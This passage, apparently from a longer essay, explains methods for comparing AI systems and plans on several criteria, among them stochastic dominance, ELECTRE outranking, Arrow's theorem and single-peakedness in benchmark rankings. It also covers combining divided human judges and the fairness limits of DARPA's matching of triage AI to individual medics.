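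Plan B leads in the last column only because the refitted scale inflates small differences in demand served, so a tester still has to set the scales beforehand.

### Order for judgements, real differences for cost

A weighted sum also requires a number for acceptability. A saving of $10 million is twice a saving of $5 million, but a judge's comparisons establish the order of outcomes much more firmly than the distances between them. *Generalised stochastic dominance* uses only the information each criterion provides. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2023) developed it for comparing machine-learning methods, and *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to a mixture of human ratings and automatic scores.

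The method compares systems over many scenarios. System *S* dominates system *T* if

average of *u*(outcome of *S*) ≥ average of *u*(outcome of *T*)

for every utility function *u* that respects two rules:

- An outcome that is at least as good on every criterion has at least as high a utility.
- Take two improvements, neither of which makes any criterion worse. One is worth at least as much as the other if it brings at least as large a gain on every measured criterion and its range on every judged criterion includes the other's range.

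Under the second rule, saving $10 million is worth at least as much as saving $2 million if the district is treated the same in both cases. The rule does not determine whether a change from "bad" to "fair" is worth more than a change from "fair" to "good".

Here are three invented planners in two equally likely winters:

| Planner | Mild winter | Severe winter |
|---|---|---|
| X | $40 million, fair | $62 million, fair |
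| Y | $50 million, fair | $60 million, fair |
| Z | $40 million, good | $62 million, bad |

If we knew only the order of the costs, we could not rank X and Y, because X has both the lowest cost and the highest. When we also use the size of the differences, X dominates Y. It saves $10 million in the mild winter and costs $2 million more in the severe one, and under every permitted *u* the saving counts for at least as much as the extra cost. But X and Z remain incomparable, because some permitted functions give great value to "good" treatment and others put a heavy penalty on "bad". A tester who coded the three levels as 2, 1 and 0 would call X and Z exactly equal, although nothing the judge said supports that.

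*S* dominates *T* if its average utility is at least as high as *T*'s even under the permitted utility function least favourable to *S*. Finding that function is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, but solving it becomes slow when there are many different outcomes. Adding or removing other systems does not affect the result for *S* and *T*.

Jansen and colleagues tested eight classifiers, programs that sort cases into two categories, on 16 public data sets using three measures of predictive quality. One classifier, gradient boosting, dominated the other seven when they treated the size of the differences in score as meaningful on all three measures. When they used only the order of the scores, just 2 of the 28 pairs were comparable and there was no overall winner, so the size of the differences added a lot of information.

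These results describe the 16 data sets. The researchers also tested whether the differences would extend to other data sets. The basic version of their test found no significant differences after correction for the number of comparisons. A second version, which requires every real improvement to count for at least a tiny amount, found gradient boosting significantly better than five of the seven other methods when each comparison was taken separately.

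Garces Arias and colleagues asked whether human writing is still competitive with text from a language model. For 50 prompts, they compared a human continuation with five from the same model, each generated by a different method of choosing the next word. Two people rated the texts from 1 to 5, and an automatic score was also computed. The researchers used only the order of the ratings, but they also used the size of the differences in the automatic score. They found, with statistical significance, that none of the five methods dominated the human text. The result would stop being significant if more than one of the 50 prompts came from a different source than the rest. The two raters also co-wrote the paper, although they did not know which text was which. Being non-dominated is a modest achievement and does not show that the human text was better.

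Comparing whole outcomes also preserves links between criteria that separate averages would lose. Two planners might have the same average cost and treat the district equally well on average, but one treats it badly only in winters when it also overspends, and the other only in winters when it saves money. Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024) keep such links when comparing language models in *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*. They say one system dominates another if their outcomes can be paired so that the first is at least as good on every metric in every pair. They also measure how far a system is from dominating another, so a few exceptions need not make the two incomparable.

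### Outranking and the veto

Outranking methods ask whether there is a good enough case for saying that one option is at least as good as another. The best-known family is ELECTRE, which dates from the 1960s. According to *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026), option *a* outranks option *b* if it passes two tests:

- *Concordance*: the criteria on which *a* is at least as good as *b* have a large enough share of the total weight.
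- *Veto*: *a* is not worse than *b* by more than a set amount, the veto threshold, on any criterion. Not all versions include this test.

The method still needs weights, but they set how many votes each criterion gets, rather than how much of one criterion makup for a loss on another. Suppose cost, demand served and rural outages have equal weights, and a plan needs two of the three votes to outrank another. Differences of up to 0.2 percentage points in demand served count as ties. Even with enough votes, a plan cannot outrank another if it costs over $25 million more, serves over 1 percentage point less demand, or causes over 10 more outage hours a year.

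Plans A and B then outrank each other. A is cheaper, B has fewer outages, they tie on demand served, and neither difference is large enough for a veto. The same is true of B and C. But neither A nor C outranks the other, because A's 16 extra outage hours and C's extra $30 million are each large enough for a veto. Plan D outranks none of the others, because it serves over 2 percentage points less demand than any of them.

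Plan B is therefore the only plan that outranks all the others, even though no choice of weights gives it the best weighted sum of cost and acceptability. It does well under this method because it has no severe weakness relative to any other plan. But the result depends on the thresholds. With a veto threshold of $35 million for cost, plan C would also outrank every other plan.

Unlike a limit, a veto applies to the difference between two plans. If every plan left the district without power for 100 hours, no plan would trigger the veto on outages, but all would exceed a 12-hour limit.

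Figueira, Greco and Roy (2019), in *ELECTRE-Score*, recommend ELECTRE for criteria with very different scales, including qualitative ones, and for decision makers who do not want strengths to compensate for every weakness. They also list its drawbacks. Outranking can be intransitive, as it is here: A outranks B and B outranks C, but A does not outrank C. Adding another option can also change the results. They prefer a value function when all the criteria are quantitative and precise and the decision maker accepts trade-offs throughout. *A theoretical look at ELECTRE TRI-nB and related sorting models* (2020) notes, however, that both main ways of defining outranking respect dominance. The review of wellbeing indices reports no known official index that uses ELECTRE, so there is little experience of defending its thresholds in public.

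### Criteria as voters

A simpler approach compares two plans by giving each criterion one vote. The vote on cost goes to the cheaper plan, the vote on demand served goes to the more reliable one, and so on. The plan with more votes wins. (People can also be the voters, which raises further problems.) *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) recommends voting rules for AI benchmarks because rankings on different criteria can be combined without a common unit.

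*Arrow's theorem*, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950, limits what any such rule can do. If there are at least three options and two criteria, no rule for turning the criteria's rankings into an overall ranking meets all five of these conditions:

| Condition | What it requires of an evaluation | A method that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every possible combination of rankings | A rule that accepts only certain patterns of rankings |
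| Social ordering | The result ranks all the options, without cycles | Pairwise majority |
| Weak Pareto | If every criterion ranks B above A, so does the result | A ranking fixed in advance |
| Non-dictatorship | No single criterion always decides | A strict order of priority |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of A and B depends only on how each criterion ranks those two | Averaging each option's ranks |

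The conditions are not equally important for an evaluation. A dictator is plainly unfair among people, but a tester may have good reasons to let one criterion, such as safety, decide whenever two systems differ on it. Social ordering also matters less to a tester who needs only a winner or a shortlist. Discarding dominated options violates this condition as well, but the violation is easy to see because the method leaves many pairs unranked.

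The theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. A weighted sum on fixed scales avoids the problem because it uses the sizes of the differences, but it requires specifying how much of a gain on one objective makes up for a given loss on another.

### Cycles and reversals in a real benchmark

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for these problems in HELM MMLU, which tests language models with exam questions in 57 subjects and also records measures such as the time they take. The 23 models are several years old, but this does not affect the logic. In formal logic, three of them had these results:

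| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length of answer (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Higher accuracy, shorter times and shorter answers are better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model wins one comparison and loses one, so choosing by a majority of the criteria doesn't produce an overall winner.

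Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. They searched many sets of three models and three metrics, and counted a subject if they found a single cycle. Cycles are therefore easy to find, but this doesn't mean that most comparisons contain one. In a broader test with fixed sets of models and metrics, the majority's ranking had no cycles in 94 percent of cases.

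Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles but violates independence. For each subject, the researchers ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, the addition reversed the order of at least two of the original 15. In world history, for example, Claude 3 Opus was ahead of GPT-3.5 until Llama 2 was added. Llama 2 was less accurate than all the others, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so of the two, only Claude dropped in the ranking for time.

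Rofin and colleagues measured this instability for several rules on GLUE, an older language benchmark with 30 entries. They started with two random entries and added the others one at a time. The order of the first two changed about eight times on average under a rule based on average ranks, about three times under a rule based on pairwise majorities, and never when the scores were averaged.

### Why single-peaked rankings have no cycles

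Arrow's theorem assumes that a rule must work for every possible combination of rankings, but real criteria may produce only some of them. Rankings are *single-peaked* if the options can be arranged in a line so that each criterion ranks one option highest and, on each side of it, ranks options lower the further away they are.

The four plans fit this pattern when ordered by cost as D, A, B, C. Cost peaks at D and falls steadily to C. Demand served peaks at B and falls on both sides. Acceptability peaks at C and falls towards A and D, which tie.

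When the number of criteria is odd, the option at the middle peak beats every other option. The three peaks are at D, B and C, so the middle one is B. B ranks higher than any plan to its left on demand served and acceptability, and higher than any plan to its right on demand served and cost. The tester can then remove B and repeat the argument for the remaining plans, whose rankings are still single-peaked. If there are no ties, each round has a winner, and the winners form a complete ranking. A cycle is impossible because at least one option in it would lose to an option ranked below it.

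The three language models cannot be arranged along such a line, because the middle model must not rank last on any metric. Each of the three ranks last on one: GPT-3.5 on accuracy, GPT-4 on time and Qwen1.5 on length.

Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. For 1,426 of them (41 percent), the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. But four of the six metrics measured accuracy and differed only in details such as how much extra text an answer could contain.

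| Metrics in the combination | Single-peaked in every subject |
|---|---|
| Accuracy metrics only | 411 of 415 (99%) |
| At least one of time and length | 1,015 of 3,071 (33%) |

The method of breaking ties also raised the overall figure. The researchers broke ties in the same alphabetical order for every metric, and when they broke them at random instead, the figure fell from 41 to about 30 percent.

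The combinations most relevant to a tester with conflicting objectives are those with one accuracy metric, time and length. Taking each subject separately, only 40 percent of these cases were single-peaked, which is no more than chance would produce (46 percent for random rankings of the same size). Majority rule still produced a consistent ranking in 81 percent of these cases, which is possible because single-peakedness is sufficient for consistency but not necessary.

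### Whether ethical criteria follow the same pattern

None of these metrics measures an ethical criterion, so the study does not show how often ethical criteria would be single-peaked. The four plans suggest that they might be when plans differ mainly in how much they spend and more spending gradually improves the district's treatment, since the plans then fall naturally on a line ordered by cost.

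Plans can also reflect different ideas of fairness about who bears the outages. Suppose the planner adds plan E, which protects the rural lines by disconnecting parts of the city first. It costs $50 million, serves 99.25 percent of demand and leaves the district without power for 8 hours a year, so it is more acceptable than B but less acceptable than C. Adding E creates a cycle: B beats C on cost and demand served, C beats E on demand served and acceptability, and E beats B on cost and acceptability.

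Several ethical measures that agree would again produce a clear ranking, as the accuracy metrics did. A tester could include the residents' verdicts, a language-model judge's verdicts and the outage hours as three separate criteria. Their rankings would probably be similar, but the district's treatment would then count three times and cost only once. The choice of criteria therefore affects how much each concern counts. Splitting cost into construction and maintenance would shift the result back toward cost.

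When no line exists, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking the majority's ranking directly. If it contains a cycle, the tester should look for an option that beats every other one and, if no option does, report the smallest group whose members all beat every option outside it. With plan E on the list, that group is B, C and E, which eliminates A and D. The researchers compared seven classifiers on accuracy and two kinds of computing time, using 80 data sets from OpenML, a public collection. No data set had single-peaked rankings, but 40 had a consistent majority ranking, and another 21 had a classifier that beat all the others. The method gave a shortlist in 18 of the remaining 19.

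### What a vote discards

Plan B wins the original vote against C because it is $12 million cheaper and serves 0.1 percentage points more demand. Each of these advantages counts as one vote, and so does C's advantage of 8 fewer outage hours. If C served 99.5 percent of demand instead of 99.3, it would win the vote on demand and beat every other plan. Few people would choose a grid based on such a small difference, which may be smaller than the error in the simulation.

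A vote does not reflect the size of differences, such as when one plan is slightly worse on two criteria and enormously better on a third. Gordienko and colleagues allow a criterion to have extra votes, which makes it more important in every comparison but still does not account for how large each difference is. This omission is most serious for ethical criteria, where a difference between 12 and 13 outage hours affects the vote as much as one between 12 and 500.

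Small differences are also the most likely to be wrong. When Gordienko and colleagues recalculated all three metrics on random resamples of the exam questions, the original winner still beat every other model in 87 percent of the resamples, but the full ranking stayed the same in only 76 percent. Ranking by acceptability adds further error because judges contradict themselves about close cases, and each pair they put in the wrong order can switch a whole vote. A tester can treat differences within the margin of error as ties, as ELECTRE does, and print the size of each difference beside the vote. Readers would then see that a 0.1-point difference in demand served decided the choice between B and C.

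## When the judges disagree

The acceptability figures in the four-plan example come from one judge, but a power grid serves many people. Suppose ten of them each compare plans A and C, and six choose C. Perhaps six firmly prefer C and four firmly prefer A, or perhaps all ten are wavering and each would choose C about 60 percent of the time.

### What pooling hides

A *pooled* model treats all the answers as if a single judge had given them. In the probit model with λ = 0.5, a 60 percent share for plan C places it 0.18 above plan A, and the other 40 percent of answers count as random error. This describes the wavering group well, but nobody in the divided group thinks C is only slightly better. Six people think it is much better, and four think it is much worse.

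The mistake also affects which questions the tester asks next. Once a pooled model has a precise estimate of the 60 percent, it treats the remaining uncertainty about A and C as noise, so it assigns almost no information gain to another comparison of them. A search that picks questions for their information about preferences therefore tends to skip the pairs that divide people. Yet in the divided group, asking a new resident about A and C would reveal which side that resident is on, which provides 0.97 bits of information.

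### Telling disagreement from noise

Asking each person the same question twice separates the two cases:

| | Divided group | Wavering group |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in favour of C | 60% | 60% |
| Two different people give different answers | 53% | 48% |
| One person gives different answers on two occasions | 0% | 48% |

Most groups will be somewhere in between. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of occasions on which person *i* chooses C, and let *p* be the average of these shares. The variance of a single answer then has two parts:

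*p*(1 − *p*) = variance of *p*ᵢ between people + average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ).

The variance between people measures disagreement, and the remaining variance measures noise. The total variance is 0.24 whenever *p* is 60 percent. It is all disagreement in the divided group and all noise in the wavering one. If six people choose C 90 percent of the time and the other four choose it 15 percent of the time, disagreement accounts for 0.135 of the total and noise for 0.105.

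A tester who repeats the question only a few times has to allow for chance. If ten waverers answer five times each, some will happen to choose C four times and others only twice, so their observed shares will have a variance of about 0.05 even though they all have the same view. The tester should also space out the repeats and change the order of the plans, so that people don't just repeat the answers they remember. Noise can be a large part of the total. In the kidney studies, two models of the same person agreed only slightly more often than models of two different people.

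Repeating one question gives information about only one pair of plans. To cover other outcomes, the tester can fit a separate preference model for each person, but this takes more answers than most residents will give. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* that an accurate profile of how one person decides which casualties to treat first requires 30 to 50 questions per scenario.

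A less demanding option is to use one model per group, such as one for rural residents and one for city customers. The tester can hold back some answers and check whether the group models predict them better than a pooled model does. If they don't, people may still disagree, but not according to whether they live in the city or the country.

### Comparing utilities between people

Averaging the utilities from separate models can rank the plans arbitrarily, because each person's comparisons don't determine the zero or the unit of that person's scale. Suppose a resident's model gives plan C a utility of 1 and plan A a utility of 0, and a city customer's model gives the reverse. Both plans then average 0.5. If the tester multiplies the resident's utilities and λ by 10, the resident's model makes exactly the same predictions, but plan C's average rises to 5 while plan A's stays at 0.5.

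Using the same λ for everyone fixes the units, but it gives more influence to people who answer consistently. If √2 λ is 1, a person who chooses C 98 percent of the time has a gap of 2.05 between the plans. That outweighs four people who each choose A 69 percent of the time, because their gaps of 0.50 add up to slightly less. Yet an engineer may pick the cheaper plan every time out of habit, while a resident with far more at stake agonises over the choice.

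More comparisons will not help, because none of them measures one person's gain against another person's loss. Every method of combining the judgements must either assume how to weigh the two or avoid weighing them.

### Four ways to reach a verdict

Suppose the six people who prefer plan C live in the rural district and have the acceptability scores from the four-plan example. The four who prefer plan A are city customers who think it unfair to charge the city's poor households for rural lines. Their scores are invented. Each group's scale runs from 0 for its least acceptable plan to 1 for its most acceptable.

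| Plan | Rural residents (6) | City customers (4) | Average per person | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.4 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 |

Under majority rule, plan C beats every other plan by six votes to four. The vote uses only how each member ranks the plans, so nobody has to compare utilities between people. But it ignores how much each side would lose, and the result depends on who is on the panel. If nine out of ten members came from the city, plan A would win every vote. With three or more groups, majorities can also form a cycle, because Arrow's theorem applies to people as well as to criteria.

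**Equalised scales.** The averages in the table assume that the difference between the worst plan and the best matters equally to everyone. Plan C wins if each person counts equally, but plan B wins if each group counts equally, with 0.55 against 0.50 for A and C.

The choice of plans can distort these scales. Suppose the planner adds a plan that leaves the district without power for 100 hours a year. The rural residents find it so bad that plan A rises to 0.8 on their new scale and plan B to 0.88. The city customers give it 0.5, so their other scores stay the same. The averages per person are then 0.88 for A, 0.81 for B and 0.60 for C, so adding a plan that nobody wants has changed the winner from C to A. Fixed reference points, such as last year's service, would prevent this.

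**Protecting the worst-off group.** Plan B has the highest score in the last column, so it wins if the tester judges each plan by the group that likes it least. This rule assumes that a rural resident's 0.4 is worse than a city customer's 0.7, which the comparisons can't establish. The tester could instead define the worst-off group by an outcome, such as outage hours. If the rural district has the most outage hours under every plan, the rule selects plan C, and the city customers' complaint about their bills no longer affects the choice.

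The tester can keep the groups' verdicts separate by asking each group which plans it would accept. If rural residents accept scores of at least 0.3 and city customers accept scores of at least 0.6, the residents accept plans B and C and the customers accept A and B. Plan B is then the only plan both groups accept, and the tester has not compared one person's welfare with another's. If the residents accepted only plan C, no plan would be acceptable to both groups. The report would then show the utility which group would object to each plan, and the utility would have to defend its choice to that group.

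### A compromise inside a prompt

Parashar and colleagues left this choice to the language-model judge by listing four stakeholders' concerns in a single prompt and asking for a fair compromise. After they deleted cost from the utility operator's list, the search moved to more expensive plans with better coverage. They explain that cost had more priority under the original prompt because the operator had mentioned it, which suggests that a concern may get more weight the more often it is mentioned in the prompt.

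As a rough check, the table uses the lists to compare two simple rules that the model might have followed. One gives every mention the same weight, and the other gives every stakeholder the same weight and divides it equally among that stakeholder's concerns.

| | Weight on cost, before and after the deletion | Weight on priority, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Every mention counts equally | 29%, then 17% | 29%, then 33% |
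| Every stakeholder counts equally | 37.5%, then 25% | 25%, then 25% |

Both rules predict more expensive plans after the deletion, as would almost any sensible compromise, because one party no longer asks for low costs. The experiment therefore shows that the model responds to the lists, but not how it combines them.

A tester could get better evidence by adding resilience to the market operator's list in the prompt, which contains only cost. If the model counts mentions, cost and priority should remain equally important, but if it counts stakeholders, cost should lose a third of its weight because the market operator would then have two concerns.

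The tester could also merge the policymaker and the community advocate, whose lists are identical, into one stakeholder. Priority would then lose about a third of its weight under either counting rule, but a judge that protects whoever does worst should give the same verdicts as before.

The model effectively chose the compromise rule. The four stakeholders were only descriptions, so they could not object to the rule or say how much extra cost they would accept for better coverage. Parashar and colleagues say they take ethical criteria as given and do not recommend which are correct. They present the test as a case that no handwritten score can capture, so they also had no score to check the compromise against.

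SEED-SET's preference model then fits one fixed utility to the compromise, as if the four stakeholders were one person. A tester could avoid this by fitting a preference model for each stakeholder, as Parashar and colleagues did in a separate test with two stakeholders. With all four models, a program could apply several compromise rules to the same plans and show where the results differ.

### Social choice as a source of tests

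*Social choice theory* is the study of how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI development. They argue that collective decisions arise at nearly every stage: whether to use AI for a task at all, which data to collect, how to combine conflicting labels from annotators, and which metrics to optimise. At present, a few developers usually make these decisions. The paper includes no experiments and does not recommend a particular procedure.

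One of its ideas is useful for testing. Bachmann and colleagues treat a finished AI system as a rule that turns people's preferences into an outcome, so a tester can check it against the formal conditions that social choice theorists use for voting rules. Some of these conditions would work as metamorphic tests of the four-stakeholder prompt, because they require no correct answer:

- Exchange the lists of the policymaker and the market operator. If all stakeholders count equally, the judge's choice between two plans should not change.
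- Give all four stakeholders the same list, containing only cost. The judge should choose the cheaper plan.

A judge that fails the exchange test may be giving more weight to whoever has the more important title. The unequal weighting could also be deliberate, since some groups may deserve more influence over a decision that affects them more. Bachmann and colleagues accept that the weights of different groups may need to vary from stage to stage, and want people to set them democratically, for instance through a council advised by experts. Someone would still have to choose the council, but in the grid example it could at least decide whether to count people or communities before anyone knows which plan would win.

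### Matching a system to one person

DARPA's In the Moment programme instead matches a system to a particular decision-maker. Its main application is medical triage, deciding which casualties to treat first when there are too many to treat at once. Engineers usually decide whether to trust a system by comparing its answers with the correct ones. In its call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), DARPA notes that this is impossible where trusted experts disagree, and concludes that "a different basis for trust must be found". It proposes basing trust on the system's resemblance to trusted people, and defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to the system.

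DARPA took the idea from medical imaging, as it explains in *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022). Radiologists often disagree about where the edge of an organ lies, so researchers accept an algorithm's outline if it falls within the range of outlines that experts draw. This shows that a system can be as good as an expert without matching a single correct answer, but it doesn't settle which expert the system should follow when a decision has to favour one casualty over another. DARPA rejects a single set of built-in values because commanders' intentions change from one situation to the next. The programme's current page, *In the Moment*, also mentions matching systems to groups, which would bring back the problem of pooling judgements.

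McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results for 64 military medical personnel, most of them probably combat medics, who made up 52 of the 75 people recruited. The researchers first measured four attributes of each participant:

- *Merit focus* is how far the person gives priority to patients according to their moral responsibility for the situation.
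- *Affiliation focus* is how far the person favours patients with closer ties to their own military unit.
- *Personal safety* is how far the person puts their own safety first when there is danger.
- *Search or stay* is how far the person would look for more casualties instead of treating the current ones.

Each participant then saw decisions by three systems and rated how much they trusted each: one that closely matched their own attributes, one that matched them poorly, and an unmatched baseline. The better a system matched participants, the more they trusted it. The slope (B) was 0.289 and the correlation (r) was 0.23 when systems were matched on several attributes at once, compared with 0.257 and 0.22 for single attributes.

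The slope depends on the units of both scales, so the correlation is easier to interpret. A correlation of 0.23 means that the match accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in trust ratings. When participants had to choose between the matched system and the baseline, however, they delegated to the matched one in 85 percent of decisions. These results are compatible because some people rate every system high and others rate every system low. This weakens the correlation, but a small difference between two systems can still decide a direct choice. According to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, one of the contractors, the programme aimed to raise the delegation rate from 60 to 85 percent. Because participants had to choose one of the two systems, this rate does not show how many would delegate to an AI system if they could refuse.

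Cohn and colleagues describe earlier studies with less consistent results. These studies used two other attributes: how much a person values saving the most lives, and how much they value patients' later quality of life. Participants did not know whether a person or an AI system had made the decisions they were rating. In a study of 32 people, the match between participant and decision-maker did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. After the researchers clarified the scenarios and changed the systems, the match predicted trust for saving lives but not for quality of life. When they rescored the same answers with a new method, it predicted trust for both. A result that appears only after rescoring is weaker evidence than a new study would be, and the later work by McVay and colleagues used different attributes.

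The programme's central finding is the title of an October 2025 journal paper, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*. In the same month, the British defence laboratory Dstl ran a trial using the programme's methods. It was still analysing the results when it published *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* in March 2026.

### How the match is measured

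Cohn and colleagues describe a person's attribute by a probability distribution, because people do not always decide the same way. They compare the person's distribution *P* with the system's distribution *Q* using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*,

*D* = *H*((*P* + *Q*)/2) − (*H*(*P*) + *H*(*Q*))/2,

where *H* is entropy. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions that do not overlap.

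A simplified case with two options shows what this rewards. Suppose a medic chooses, in 80 percent of cases, the option that saves more lives.

| How often the system chooses to save more lives | Divergence from the medic |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0 bits |
| 50% | 0.07 bits |
| 100% | 0.11 bits |

A system that tosses a coin matches the medic better than one that always saves more lives. If the medic had good reasons for the exceptions, the consistent system misses something. But if the exceptions were mistakes made under pressure, the measure penalises the system for not making them. A system can also score a perfect 0 while making its exceptions in entirely different cases from the medic's. Asking the medic the same questions again would help here too, because it would show which exceptions the medic would repeat.

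### Why trust does not establish fairness

Medics rate how much they trust a system, but its decisions affect the casualties. Suppose two soldiers from different units have equally serious injuries, and a medic treats the soldier from their own unit first 90 percent of the time. A system that closely matches this medic will do the same. The medic may trust it more than a system that gives each soldier an equal chance of being treated first, although the equal-chance system would be better for soldiers from the other unit.

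*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the programme itself, defines fairness as treating people the same way whatever their group, and gives favouring one's own group as an example of unfairness. By that definition, a system that closely matches a medic with a strong affiliation focus is unfair because it reproduces that focus.

Matching can also change who gets help when the injuries are unequal. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that hits a thief and a person who was trying to stop the thief. An unmatched language model treats the thief first because the thief's injuries are more serious. When the researchers instruct it to give weight to moral merit, it treats the other person first. Some medics would agree with that decision and trust the system more for it, but their agreement does not answer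 the thief's complaint about being treated second despite having worse injuries.

People may also trust a verdict because it confirms what they already think. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* links its finding of this kind to motivated reasoning, but notes that favouring such information can sometimes be rational. A medic with sound judgement has good reason to trust a system that decides the same way, but one with poor judgement will feel the same trust without that reason.

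A matched system need not be less fair than the medic whose decisions it takes over, and armies already accept that medics differ. But an army could copy one medic's profile to hundreds of units, while a single medic treats a limited number of casualties. Cohn and colleagues warn that outcomes may depart from medical standards if a system leans towards the reasoning of one or a few people. They add that matching can amplify individual biases, for example by giving patients with severe disabilities lower priority when the medic puts great weight on quality of life.

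*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person deciding whether to delegate to a system would consider its values, how accurate its beliefs are, and what actions are open to it. A system that shares a medic's priorities but misreads a pulse could do more harm than an accurate one with slightly different priorities.

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) objects more broadly that research on trust tends to treat delegation as the main question, when it is only one of several ways to settle how a decision should be made. Others include following a rule fixed in advance and proceeding in small steps. For example, an army could require medics to draw lots between two equally injured soldiers from different units, which would be fair to both units whether or not the medics liked the results.

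Matching also assumes there is a suitable person to match. A combat medic has the authority to decide and answers for the result, but nobody has a comparable role in the grid dispute. A planner matched to the head of the utility might win that person's trust and still leave the rural district with 20 outage hours a year.

Cohn and colleagues want personalisation to stay within medical doctrine and ethical baselines. A tester could enforce one such baseline by swapping the two soldiers' units but not their injuries, and requiring the system to still treat the same soldier first. The system could still follow the medic's preference on whether to search for more casualties. Somebody would have to decide which attributes a system may copy, and soldiers from other units should have a say.
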